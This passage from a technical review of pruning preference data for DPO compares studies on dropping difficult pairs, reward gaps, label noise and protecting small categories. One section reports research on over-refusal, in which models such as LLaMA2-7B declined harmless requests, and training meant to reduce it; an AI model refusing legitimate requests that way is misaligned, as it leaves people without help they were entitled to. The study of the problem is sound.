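| DPO, after a reward model corrects labels | 15.4 | 10.9 | 19.1 | 16.2 |
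| WPO, all pairs | 24.4 | 16.7 | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| Selective DPO, easier half | 27.1 | 17.0 | 24.9 | 24.1 |

Selective DPO beat ordinary DPO by 12.0 points on Mistral and 6.7 on Llama. But WPO achieved about three quarters of that gain without discarding any pairs, and on Arena-Hard it came within one point of Selective DPO. Much of the harm from difficult pairs therefore seems to depend on the loss function.

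The retained fraction of 50% also suits AlpacaEval better than other tests. Gao and colleagues chose it from results on the same 805 questions that AlpacaEval 2 uses, with a reward model as the judge. On the average of six tests of knowledge and reasoning, the easier half did worse than ordinary DPO on three of four models:

| Model | DPO, all pairs | Selective DPO, 50% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.5 | 58.4 |
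| Llama-3-8B | 66.2 | 64.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68.2 | 67.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 73.5 | 74.0 |

On Mistral, keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised the average to 62.1, above ordinary DPO. A team that uses a chat benchmark to choose how much data to keep may therefore remove too much for other tasks.

### Are the difficult pairs errors?

Gao and colleagues argue that difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity and are not mainly mislabelled. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% did not help, as described earlier, but what this rules out depends on how many of them were wrong:

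| Labels on the hardest 40% | Wrong before the flip | Wrong after the flip | Expected effect of flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | Few | Most | Clear harm |
| Coin flips | Half | Half | None |
| Mostly wrong | Most | Few | Clear gain |

The test rules out only the last row. If the hardest pairs were toss-ups, flipping would leave their labels exactly as noisy as before.

Two other tests have the same weakness. Letting a reward model correct suspicious labels added only 0.3 points on Mistral and 0.9 on Llama, so mistakes that a reward model can detect are probably not the main problem. But a reward model can't correct the label on a pair that has no right answer. Label smoothing, which trained the model as if every label had a 60% chance of being right, changed the results by half a point or less, but it assumes the same 60% for the rainwater pair as for a real toss-up.

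The experiments also tested whether the model forgot easy pairs once it reached the difficult ones. Mixing random pairs into every batch made no difference, and neither did changing the learning rate.

Gao and colleagues found that difficult pairs did more harm on UltraFeedback than on Argilla's dpo-mix-7k, a curated set of about 7,000 pairs. They connect this with known labelling errors in UltraFeedback, which suggests that noise contributes to the harm.

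A team can find out why its hardest pairs are hard by having three careful judges each relabel 200 of them, which costs about $400 at $0.67 a label. If the judges mostly confirm the original labels, the pairs are probably too hard for the model, and a larger model could learn from them. Otherwise, the labels are wrong or the pairs are ambiguous.

### Model size and the best fraction

The strongest evidence for the capacity explanation comes from three Qwen-2.5 models of different sizes. Gao and colleagues sorted the Argilla pairs from easy to difficult and measured the win rate when different fractions were kept, with ten runs per model. They fitted a parabola to each model's results and took its peak as the best fraction to keep.

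| Model size | Best retained fraction | Approximate number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 63.7% | 4,500 |
| 7 billion | 71.2% | 5,000 |
| 14 billion | 81.3% | 5,700 |

Another possible explanation is that a larger scoring model separates good pairs from bad ones better than the models used for the ranking, which were the same size as the trained model. A team with a better scorer can remove the bad pairs while discarding fewer good ones, so it keeps more data even if every harmful pair is an error.

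The calculation at the start of this section gives a rough idea of how much this could explain. If 16% of labels are wrong, dropping every pair on which the scorer disagrees with the label leaves 64% of the data when the scorer misranks 30% of pairs, and 81% when it misranks 5%. Going from 3 to 14 billion parameters is unlikely to improve a scorer that much, since by Anthropic's 2022 formula it would add about one percentage point of accuracy. Better scoring is therefore probably only part of the explanation. Someone could test this by training the 3-billion-parameter model on pairs ranked by the 14-billion-parameter one and checking whether its best fraction rises.

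The best fraction of the data to keep rises by about 8 percentage points each time the model doubles in size. If that trend continued, it would be best to keep all the data for a model with about 70 billion parameters. The trend comes from only three model sizes and one small dataset, which is too little for a firm prediction, but it suggests that a cut that helps a small model may hurt a large one.

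The exact fraction matters less than it may seem. Near the top of a parabola, the drop grows with the square of the distance from the peak, so missing the best fraction by 5 points causes a sixteenth of the drop that missing it by 20 does.

How much to cut depends at least as much on dataset quality as on model size. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did well with half of UltraFeedback, while the 7-billion-parameter model could use 71% of the curated Argilla set.

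### Reruns of Selective DPO

When Pang and colleagues reran Selective DPO, most of its advantage disappeared. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2 in per cent.

| Starting model and data | DPO, length-controlled | Selective DPO, length-controlled | DPO, raw | Selective DPO, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 9.37 | 8.85 | 16.77 | 30.43 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 5.14 | 3.91 | 4.72 | 5.47 |
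| Qwen-2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | 2.38 | 3.12 | 3.60 | 5.59 |
| Llama-3-8B, Argilla | 2.90 | 3.59 | 12.17 | 5.22 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on-policy pairs | 19.53 | 3.25 | 20.25 | 1.12 |

Much of the difference from the original results comes from the judge. Pang and colleagues used GPT-4.1, while the earlier scores came from GPT-4 Turbo. For ordinary DPO on Llama and Mistral, they tested the SimPO project's public models, whose published scores Gao and colleagues had used as their baseline. The Llama model's length-controlled win rate fell from 18.2% to 9.4%, and the Mistral model's from 15.1% to 5.1%. Win rates under different judges are not comparable, and a stricter judge leaves less room for differences between methods.

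Most of the length-controlled differences are also too small to interpret, given standard errors of 1.3 and 1.8 points for the two Llama models trained on UltraFeedback and about 0.7 for the two Mistral models. Selective DPO's raw win rate on Mistral is 5.47% in one of the paper's tables and 3.73% in another. On Argilla, both methods scored below the untrained model's length-controlled 3.73%, so that comparison is weak evidence about pruning.

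Response length matters more. Selective DPO nearly doubled Llama's raw win rate on UltraFeedback, but the gain vanished after the win rate was corrected for length. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO, their method, favors longer responses. With their own judge, though, most of the gain on Llama remained after the length correction.

Training settings can also change the results by several points. In the original experiments, training all of Llama's weights gave a length-controlled win rate of 24.9%, while LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, gave 21.1%. The original experiments also used one pass over the Argilla data, while the rerun used two.

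Llama-3-8B-Instruct's result of 3.25% after losing half the pairs is too low for pruning alone to explain. Deng and colleagues trained the same model on a random tenth of a similar on-policy dataset, and its length-controlled win rate was 31.5%, close to the 32.3% from all the pairs. An unsuitable learning rate or a mistake in scoring the pairs is a more likely cause. Gao and colleagues had tested only models fresh from supervised fine-tuning, and the validation losses they released are for UltraFeedback's original responses. The on-policy dataset has different responses, so it needs new validation losses.

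Pang and colleagues also tried pruning by CHES score, the measure of similarity that predicts likelihood displacement. On Llama-3-8B, the length-controlled win rate was 9.37% with all of UltraFeedback, 8.13% with 90% of it and 6.16% with half. The first drop could be chance, but the second probably isn't. So the filter that rescued refusal training seems to have hurt training on general chat data.

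### Easy pairs with an oracle

Studies that rank pairs with different scorers may disagree because their scorers make different mistakes. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues remove this problem by assuming an oracle, a reward model whose scores are treated as the truth. A pair is then difficult if the true scores of its two responses are close, regardless of which model is being trained.

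They found that easy pairs worked better than difficult ones for training reward models, for DPO and for group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The advantage was largest for small models, which agrees with the size experiment above, and it persisted when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on everything, at a fifth of the training cost. (A team still has to score all the pairs to find that 20%.)

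GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, a reward model or an automatic check scores them, and each response gets an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

GRPO training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In a group of two responses, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the scores are 5 and 1 or 3.1 and 3.0, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. An error of 0.2 in the reward model could reverse the update in the second case but not the first, so near-ties add noise to GRPO just as they do to DPO.

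*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025), which also studied GRPO, seems to contradict this. It reports that training on the hardest examples gave the largest gains, up to 47%, while training on the easiest gave the smallest. But in that paper, a hard example is a prompt on which the base model usually fails.

Suppose the model writes a group of eight responses to each prompt, and each response scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If every response in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. A model that succeeds 95% of the time produces both right and wrong answers in only 34% of groups, compared with 83% for a model that succeeds 20% of the time. In a mixed group, the scores of a right and a wrong answer differ by the full point, so a hard prompt can produce pairs that Wibisono and colleagues would call easy.

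Selecting pairs with wide gaps also helped without an oracle. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) filtered pairs by reward difference and got better reward models from three open language models. They extended the finding to DPO.

*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) selects whole prompts, keeping those on which the model's own responses differ enough to produce strong preferences. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the top 10% of prompts beat training on all the human-labelled pairs. The comparison is fair because the full-data model was evaluated at its best checkpoint, which came after 64% of the data. The method also beat selection by reward gap, most clearly when the scores came from a weak reward model with 1 billion parameters.

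### Gains from the opposite end of the ranking

Qi and colleagues recommend keeping the 10% to 15% of pairs with the smallest implicit margins. They ranked the pairs with a Llama-3-8B model that had already been through preference training, then trained a different 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on the selected tenth. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | Selected tenth | Random tenth | All pairs |
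|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, 385,000 pairs | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork, 77,000 pairs | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback, 61,000 pairs | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow, 100,000 pairs | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

The selected tenth beat the random tenth on all four datasets, but only by 0.9 to 1.3 points. With 805 questions and a win rate near 18%, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so no single difference is convincing. Together, the four results are weak evidence that the selection helped and better evidence that a tenth of these datasets is enough for AlpacaEval.

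On three of the four datasets, reward models trained on the selected tenth scored lower overall than those trained on the full dataset. The largest loss was in reasoning on Skywork, where accuracy was 61% with the selected tenth, 63% with a random tenth and 84% with all the pairs.

Qi and colleagues also trained reward models on different fractions of SHP. Overall accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, was:

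| Share of SHP kept | Pairs | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19,000 | 62.8 |
| 10% | 39,000 | 70.6 |
| 15% | 58,000 | 71.1 |
| 20% | 77,000 | 70.8 |
| 30% | 116,000 | 69.8 |
| 50% | 193,000 | 69.9 |
| 100% | 385,000 | 70.1 |

Accuracy varies by only 1.3 points when between 10% and 100% of the data is kept, so the peak at 15% could be chance. The sharp drop at 5% is more informative. Recommended percentages don't transfer well between datasets of very different sizes. A tenth of SHP is still 39,000 pairs, while a tenth of UltraFeedback is about 6,000.

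Qi and colleagues also report beating SDPO, a method they attribute to Gao and colleagues. They describe it as selecting pairs with large policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty, and they kept a tenth of the data. Selective DPO as published selects pairs by validation loss and keeps half the data, so their comparison does not test the published method.

### What each study calls difficult

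Qi and colleagues' rule sorts pairs by signed margin and takes the lowest values first, so it starts with the pairs where the scorer rates the rejected response furthest above the chosen one. This does not match their justification, which is that DPO learns most from pairs near the boundary, where the model is unsure. If the scorer ranks more than a tenth of the pairs opposite to their labels, the selected tenth contains no near-ties.

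That much disagreement is common. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found that a reward model agreed with only 70% to 80% of the labels in four of five public datasets.

The next table applies the three rules to four kinds of pair, assuming that each scorer works as intended and that more than a tenth of the pairs have negative implicit margins.

| Pair | Gao: easier half by validation loss | Wibisono: easiest fifth by true gap | Qi: lowest tenth by implicit margin |
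|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and correctly labelled, such as the rainwater pair | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| Clear to a careful judge, but the scorer prefers the wrong answer | Drop | Keep | Keep |
| Toss-up | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| Clear but mislabelled | Drop | Drop | Keep |

The second row shows how Wibisono et al. and Qi et al. can both be right. A pair with a wide true gap can still have a low implicit margin. Such a pair corrects a mistake that models make, and both rules keep it.

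The last row shows the risk of selecting pairs with low implicit margins. If 5% of labels are wrong and the scorer misranks 20% of pairs, 17% of the labels that conflict with its ranking are wrong. If 25% of labels are wrong, the share rises to 57%. The same rule therefore selects mostly useful corrections when the dataset is clean, but mostly errors when it is noisy.

The conflict with Gao and colleagues is harder to resolve, because validation loss and implicit margin rank pairs in the same order when one model does the scoring, and Gao discards pairs from the end of the ranking that Qi selects from. The two scoring models were trained differently, though. Gao's learned from the dataset itself, so a high loss marks a pair that doesn't fit the dataset's own patterns. Qi's had learned preferences from other data, so a low margin may only reflect different preferences in the two datasets.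 Qi's gains are also small, so there is little to explain.

Even so, Deng and colleagues found that the 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs with the most negative implicit margins were far worse than random ones. Their scorer had been trained on a sample of the same dataset, and they took the lowest 3% rather than the lowest 10%. Nobody has compared both scorers and both fractions in one experiment. Until someone does, keeping the lowest margins is a risky default for a dataset with an unknown flip rate.

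### How wide a gap has to be

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether the widest gaps are best. They generated 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and scored them with a reward model. They then picked seven points in each prompt's score distribution: the lowest, the highest, the mean, and one and two standard deviations above and below it. These points make 21 possible pairings, and the researchers trained four models with DPO on each pairing.

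The table shows the pairings in which the chosen response is always the highest-scoring. Win rates are length-controlled percentages. Gaps are in standard deviations, assuming normally distributed scores.

| Rejected response | Approximate gap | Llama base | Llama instruct | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 200 | 5.5 | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| Two deviations below the mean | 4.7 | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
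| One below | 3.7 | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| Mean | 2.7 | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| One above | 1.7 | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| Two above | 0.7 | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

Because the chosen response stays the same, the differences can't come from better examples to imitate. Training on pairs with small reward gaps clearly gave worse results. The reward model's labels are also least reliable for those pairs, so wrong labels may explain part of the drop.

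None of the models did best with the widest gap between chosen and rejected responses. Xiao and colleagues found that training loss was lowest for pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, and they suspect overfitting. The worst of 200 responses may be so bad that the policy learns little from avoiding it. They therefore recommend using the best of all the responses as the chosen one and the worst of only five as the rejected one.

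A team should therefore focus on pruning the pairs with the smallest score gaps. These pairs can make up a large part of a dataset. If each pair consists of two random responses to the same prompt, and the scores follow a normal distribution, about half the pairs have a gap smaller than one standard deviation of the scores.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored at least 25.4% with each of the 21 pairings. This is another sign that the 3.25% in the rerun of Selective DPO came from a failed training run.

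### When a cut removes too much

UltraMix shows what a strict filter can lose. Djuhera and colleagues built it from five public datasets, the largest of which, TuluDPO, has about 270,000 pairs. A language model rated each prompt for quality and difficulty, and a reward model scored both responses. The first version kept a pair only if it passed all of these filters:

- The prompt was good or excellent and not very easy.
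- The reward model preferred the chosen response.
- The chosen response scored above the lowest quarter of its dataset, or in the top fifth for a dataset of code.
- The pair was not a duplicate.

Filtering left 170,000 pairs. Most models had a slightly higher average over 14 benchmarks with this set than with TuluDPO, but Llama and Qwen got worse at following instructions and writing code. Djuhera and colleagues found that the filters had removed too many reasoning problems and requests for information. They added 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code, then 3,000 more on information and reasoning whose prompts had received only an average rating.

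| Training set | Pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | SmolLM-2-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 270,000 | 54.0 | 59.6 | 35.3 |
| First version | 170,000 | 54.2 | 60.5 | 34.8 |
| With mathematics and code | 187,000 | 55.4 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| With information and reasoning | 190,000 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 36.6 |

On Llama, the final set beats TuluDPO by 2.1 points, of which the 20,000 extra pairs account for 1.9. The team had to relax the filters on prompt quality and response scores, but it still required the reward model to agree with the label when it added the mathematics and code pairs. This supports first cutting pairs where the reward model disagrees with the label, and being more careful about cutting pairs based on general measures of quality.

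UltraMix beat TuluDPO on all eight models tested, by 1.1 to 1.3 points on those with 1 to 3 billion parameters and by 1.8 to 2.5 points on those with 7 or 8 billion. But UltraMix also contains pairs from four other datasets, so part of its advantage may come from those sources and not from pruning. Comparing it with 190,000 random pairs from the same five datasets would separate the two effects.

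### The evidence side by side

The win rates in this table are length-controlled results on AlpacaEval 2.

| Study | Pool size | Model size | Scorer | Retained fraction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 61,000 | 7B and 8B | Validation loss | 50% | 27.1% against 15.1% for all pairs (Mistral), 24.9% against 18.2% (Llama) |
| Gao and colleagues | 7,000 | 3B, 7B and 14B | Validation loss | 64%, 71% and 81% | Best fraction for each size |
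| Pang and colleagues, rerun | 61,000 | 7B and 8B | Validation loss | 50% | Within about a point of all pairs |
| Pang and colleagues, rerun from an instruct model | On-policy pairs | 8B | Validation loss | 50% | 3.25% against 19.53%, probably a failed run |
| Wibisono and colleagues | – | Several | Oracle's reward gap, largest first | 20% | Often matches or beats all pairs |
| Deng and colleagues | 61,000 | 8B | Outside and implicit margins, largest first | 10% | 19.5% against 17.3% for all pairs |
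| Qi and colleagues | 61,000 to 385,000 | 8B | Implicit margin, smallest first | 10% | Equal to all pairs or up to 2.4 points better |
| *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* | Human-labelled pairs | 8B | Preference variance of the prompt | 10% of prompts | Beats the best checkpoint from all pairs |
| Djuhera and colleagues | Five datasets | 1B to 8B | Reward model and prompt ratings | 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO | 1.1 to 2.5 points above TuluDPO on 14 benchmarks |

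The largest model with a stated size in the table has 14 billion parameters, and its experiment used only 7,000 pairs. It is unknown whether a 70-billion-parameter model would benefit from any cut, or whether the share kept for a 14-billion-parameter model would still be 81% if the dataset were ten or fifty times as large.

The effect of label noise is even less certain. Wibisono and colleagues tested noisy reward estimates, which are errors in the scorer rather than in the labels. The other studies used datasets with their existing errors and did not search for the best fraction at several known flip rates. A team whose labels are unusually clean (a flip rate near 5%) or unusually bad (near 40%) therefore can't take its fraction from this table and should try several, including 100%.

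## Protect the hard cases that mark a boundary

Pruning by margin across the whole dataset can remove far more of some kinds of request than of others. Suppose that 1,200 of 60,000 pairs concern borderline refusals, where the model has to choose between helping and declining, and that 80% of these pairs have margins below the dataset's median. A team that keeps the 30,000 pairs with the largest margins loses 960 borderline refusals and keeps only the 240 clearest, so their share of the data falls from 2% to 0.8%.

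An average score would hardly show the damage. If 2% of a benchmark's prompts are borderline and accuracy on them falls by 10 points, the average falls by 0.2 points.

Borderline refusals are one of several kinds of pair with small margins and a lot to teach. The examples below are invented.

| Kind of pair | Example | Why the margin is small |
|---|---|---|
| Request near the line | A novelist asks how a burglar would pick a lock. One response explains and the other declines. | Raters draw the line in different places |
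| Subtle factual error | Two biographies differ only in one date, which is wrong in the second. | The responses read alike |
| Helpfulness against caution | A patient asks about stopping a medicine. One response gives a direct answer and the other recommends a doctor. | Each response wins on one criterion |
| Rare topic | Two answers explain Estonian inheritance law. | The scorer has seen few similar pairs |
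| Minority preference | Most readers mildly like a joke and a few find it offensive. | Strong objections cancel mild approval |

### Requests near the line

Pang and colleagues argue against discarding difficult pairs, citing an experiment on safety data from *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024). In that paper, Xu, Fu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset that marks every response as safe or unsafe. They labeled the more helpful response in each pair as chosen if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise.

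When trained on all the pairs, the model gave safe responses 71.8% of the time and had a helpfulness score of −1.62. Dropping the pairs with two unsafe responses improved both figures, to 80.8% and 2.46. Dropping the pairs with two safe responses raised the safe share to 95.8% but lowered helpfulness to −2.86. A filter based on safety alone would discard those pairs because they are ties on safety, but they were the only pairs labeled for helpfulness.

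This is direct evidence that filtering preference data can do harm. But Xu and colleagues removed whole categories of pairs, not pairs with small margins, and they did not compare the result with removing random pairs. They also did not measure truthfulness, although Pang and colleagues cite them on how filtering affects trustworthiness.

*Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) made the opposite change, adding borderline prompts to the training data to reduce over-refusal, in which a model declines a legitimate request. One of the paper's prompts asks for a humorous picture of a well-known politician that respects the politician's rights, and both LLaMA2-7B and DeepSeek-R1-14B refused it.

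To find such prompts, they had a language model rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones. They then computed the average direction, in the internal states of the model they wanted to test, from harmful prompts to harmless prompts that models often refuse. A rewritten prompt scored high if its shift from the original pointed the same way. The next table compares DPO on the highest-scoring prompts with DPO on random prompts from the same pool, using the percentage of harmless requests refused (lower is better). MORBench is their own test, and OR-Bench-1k is an earlier one.

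| Model and test | Before DPO | Random prompts | Prompts near the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, MORBench | 32.6 | 32.3 | 31.8 |
| LLaMA2, OR-Bench-1k | 76.5 | 75.1 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5, MORBench | 25.4 | 24.7 | 23.9 |
| Qwen2.5, OR-Bench-1k | 52.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 |

In every row, prompts near the boundary produced at least about twice the improvement of random ones. The improvements are small, though, at most 2.8 points. The comparison also covers only harmless prompts, so a model that had become more willing to answer everything would also appear to improve. The results support the idea that borderline pairs contribute more to training than their number suggests, but they are weak evidence that losing 960 of them would do serious harm.

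### Subtle factual errors

The direct evidence on truthfulness is mixed. Pang and colleagues tested their models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Selective DPO, which drops the harder half of the pairs, did much worse than ordinary DPO on one model and slightly better on the other.

| Model | Before preference training | DPO, all pairs | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
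| Mistral-7B | 42.9 | 53.1 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.2 | 53.5 | 53.9 |

On Mistral, pruning lost about 70% of the gain. Pruning may not be the only cause, because the DPO model was again the SimPO project's public release. The choice of loss function matters about as much, since other methods that used all the pairs scored from 46.9 to 56.5 on the same model.

*Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) studied factual pairs. It scored each response for factuality, grouped pairs by the gap between the two scores, and trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with DPO on groups of equal size. On test data unlike the training data, the group with gaps between 0.1 and 0.2 beat the groups with wider and narrower gaps. Keeping only the pairs with the widest gaps, or only those with the narrowest, would have discarded the best group.

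*WorldPM* showed that extra pairs can keep improving a reward model's ability to reject plausible wrong answers even when they do not improve its scores on subjective tests. A team that uses a chat benchmark to decide how much data to keep could therefore discard pairs that would have helped the model catch errors.

Mislabeled pairs are easier to correct when they involve facts rather than taste, because someone can check the facts. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) uses binary factuality labels to correct preferences that conflict with the facts. If an annotator chose the biography with the wrong date because it read better, a fact-check would reveal the mistake, and the team could swap the chosen and rejected responses. The model would then learn something useful from the pair despite its small margin.

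### Preferences held by a minority

A small average margin can hide strong preferences. Suppose seven of ten readers rate response A one point above B, and the other three rate B two points above A. The average margin is (7 × 1 − 3 × 2) / 10 = 0.1, which looks like a tie even though every reader has a preference.

Pruning with a reward model trained on the same dataset can also erase minority views. Suppose 20% of annotators disagree with the rest on some kind of question, and one random annotator labels each pair. The reward model learns the majority's view and gives the minority's labels negative margins. A cut that starts with the most negative margins removes those labels first, so a dataset that recorded an 80–20 split now records agreement. This follows from how the scores work, but measuring how much it changes a trained policy would take an experiment.

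*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, recorded their gender, age, ethnicity and politics, and had them rate 1,761 responses to gender-related prompts. About three people rated each response on a five-point scale for toxicity and four other qualities. Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did. Ali and colleagues then combined the toxicity ratings in five ways, trained seven models with DPO on each version, and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the trained models' responses.

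| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Training only on responses where all raters agreed achieved a sixth of the reduction. Much of that shortfall may come from having less data, since raters gave different scores to 85.3% of the responses, leaving only about 260. The comparison between averaging and majority voting is more informative, because both give at most one label per response. Averaging did better by 0.071, and majority voting barely beat using a single rater. Dataset size may affect this comparison too, because three raters choosing among five options often produce no majority, and the team may have dropped those responses.

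In the experiment, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on the same number of ratings from men, which shows that whose ratings a team uses can change a model's behavior. However, the experiment measures average toxicity, not how well a model serves the people who were outvoted.

Most of the remaining evidence comes from safety classification. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups consider some items unsafe that the majority vote marks as safe. The majority vote best captured the views of groups that were the largest in their categories, such as women and white people. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that majority labels in one hate-speech dataset seem to make classifiers overconfident on contested posts. It suggests that reward models have the same problem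 but calls this an untested hypothesis.

Keeping an ambiguous pair does not protect a minority if its only label is a majority vote, because that label already omits the minority's view. A team needs the individual labels and some record of who gave them. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* points out that three labels per pair are too few, since a two-to-one split may mean that one person misread the post.

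DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, has 123 ratings per item from people in 48 combinations of demographic traits, according to *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025). That is fewer than three ratings per combination on average, so only broad groups can be compared item by item. Agreement between annotators was low (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and demographics predicted the ratings only weakly. Balancing the annotator pool by age or ethnicity would therefore not capture most of the disagreement about safety.

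### Uneven losses

Preference data provides some direct evidence about categories of request, such as the losses in coding and instruction-following after UltraMix's first filters. But the detailed studies of the worst-served categories are about images.

In *DRoP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) tested common pruning methods on image datasets with up to 1,000 classes and measured accuracy on the worst class as well as on average. Of these methods, Dynamic Uncertainty had arguably the best average accuracy on CIFAR-100 but was among the worst on the weakest class. When it cut the dataset to a tenth of its size, it removed some classes completely.

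A milder cut may do little harm. Sorscher and colleagues removed 20% of ImageNet and compared accuracy on each of its 1,000 classes before and after. The hardest classes lost only very slightly more accuracy than the others. Together, these results suggest that a team keeping 10% or 50% of its pairs should worry more about a category than a team keeping 80%. However, image labels are much more reliable than preference labels, so pruned preference data may not behave the same way.

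### When the labels are too noisy to protect

Whether the 960 borderline pairs are worth keeping depends on how accurate their labels are. If 40% of the labels are wrong, the information factor for near-ties given earlier, (1 − 2e)², is 0.04. All 960 pairs together would then provide about as much information as 38 clean labels, so keeping them would do almost nothing to protect the boundary.

New labels from experts could be worth far more. If experts are wrong on 10% of the pairs, the factor is 0.64, so the 960 pairs are worth about 614 clean labels. Relabelling them would cost $4,800 at a hypothetical $5 per expert label. The same money would buy about 7,200 ordinary labels at $0.67 each, but if those new pairs had the same mix of topics, only about 140 would concern borderline refusals, and ordinary annotators would again mislabel many of them. For this category, relabelling is a much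 better use of the money than collecting more of everything.

Badly labelled conflicts can also harm the model. In *Beyond Single*, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on separate subsets, each containing 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs. Each label came from one criterion, and they chose the subsets by how strongly the other criteria disagreed. The length-controlled win rates below are for the version of the dataset with the most conflict.

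| Training pairs | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 14.0 |
| Most conflicted 30% | 12.5 |
| Random 30% | 18.8 |
| Least conflicted 30% | 24.7 |
| All pairs | 16.4 |

Training on the most conflicted pairs was worse than no preference training, though a judge who weighed all four criteria might have labelled the same pairs well. The tests also covered general chat, so they provide little evidence of whether the model was still cautious when it needed to be.

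Djuhera and colleagues also improved Llama and Qwen on almost all benchmarks by removing pairs that a reward model ranked in the opposite order to their labels. They note that people agree with UltraFeedback's labels only 59% to 68% of the time. Pairs of two refusals are not worth keeping either, because training on them with DPO can cause the likelihood displacement described earlier. The pairs worth protecting have one response that helps and one that declines, and running a refusal classifier on both responses will find most of them.

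Asking experts does not always settle a hard case. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists used the same instructions and scoring guide to rate 360 responses from four language models to invented mental-health messages. Across eight factors, the reliability of their ratings was between 0.09 and 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. A reliability of 1 would mean that the ratings depend only on the response, not on who gave them. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong response is most dangerous.

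Interviews suggested that the three psychiatrists disagreed on principle. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. More labels from the same three would not remove these differences, and an average of their scores may match a response that none of them would give.

Preference pairs would avoid part of this problem. Some raters were consistently stricter than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, but a strict rater can still rank two responses in the same order as a lenient one. Raters with different priorities, however, will rank some pairs in opposite orders. Before paying for expert labels on a whole category, a team should therefore have three experts independently label about 100 of its pairs. If they mostly agree, relabelling will work. If they don't, the team has to decide what the model should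 do, write it down as a rule, and have the experts apply it. If they still disagree on a pair, it should not go into training with a single label.

### Cut within categories

The simplest safeguard is to keep the same fraction of each category. In the example, keeping half of every category retains 600 borderline refusals instead of 240. To hold the total at 30,000, the team drops 360 of the other pairs it would have kept, or 1.2% of them.

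This still removes the 600 closest calls. Keeping all 1,200 means giving up 960 other pairs, or 3.2%, which is a small loss if the labels are good. A minimum count protects every small category at once. For example, a team could decide never to cut a category below 1,000 pairs, and to keep it whole if it starts with fewer. To check whether the minimum is high enough, the team can run a pilot, training on 300, 600 and 1,200 borderline pairs with the rest of the data fixed, and look for where accuracy on borderline requests levels off.

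Vysogorets and colleagues go further and keep more of the categories that a model finds difficult. They train a first model on everything, measure its error on each category, and set:

retained fraction of a category = overall retained fraction × error on the category / average error

If this gives more than 100% for a category, they keep the whole category and share the surplus among the others by the same rule. Within each category, they randomly choose which examples to keep. Removing half of CIFAR-100 this way raised accuracy on the worst class from 35.8% with the full dataset to 45.4%, but average accuracy fell by almost 6 points.

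The table applies the rule to the example, using made-up error rates and keeping half of the pairs. The average error, weighted by size, is 11.3%.

| Category | Pairs | Error | Fraction by the formula | Final fraction | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 48,000 | 10% | 44% | 45% | 21,533 |
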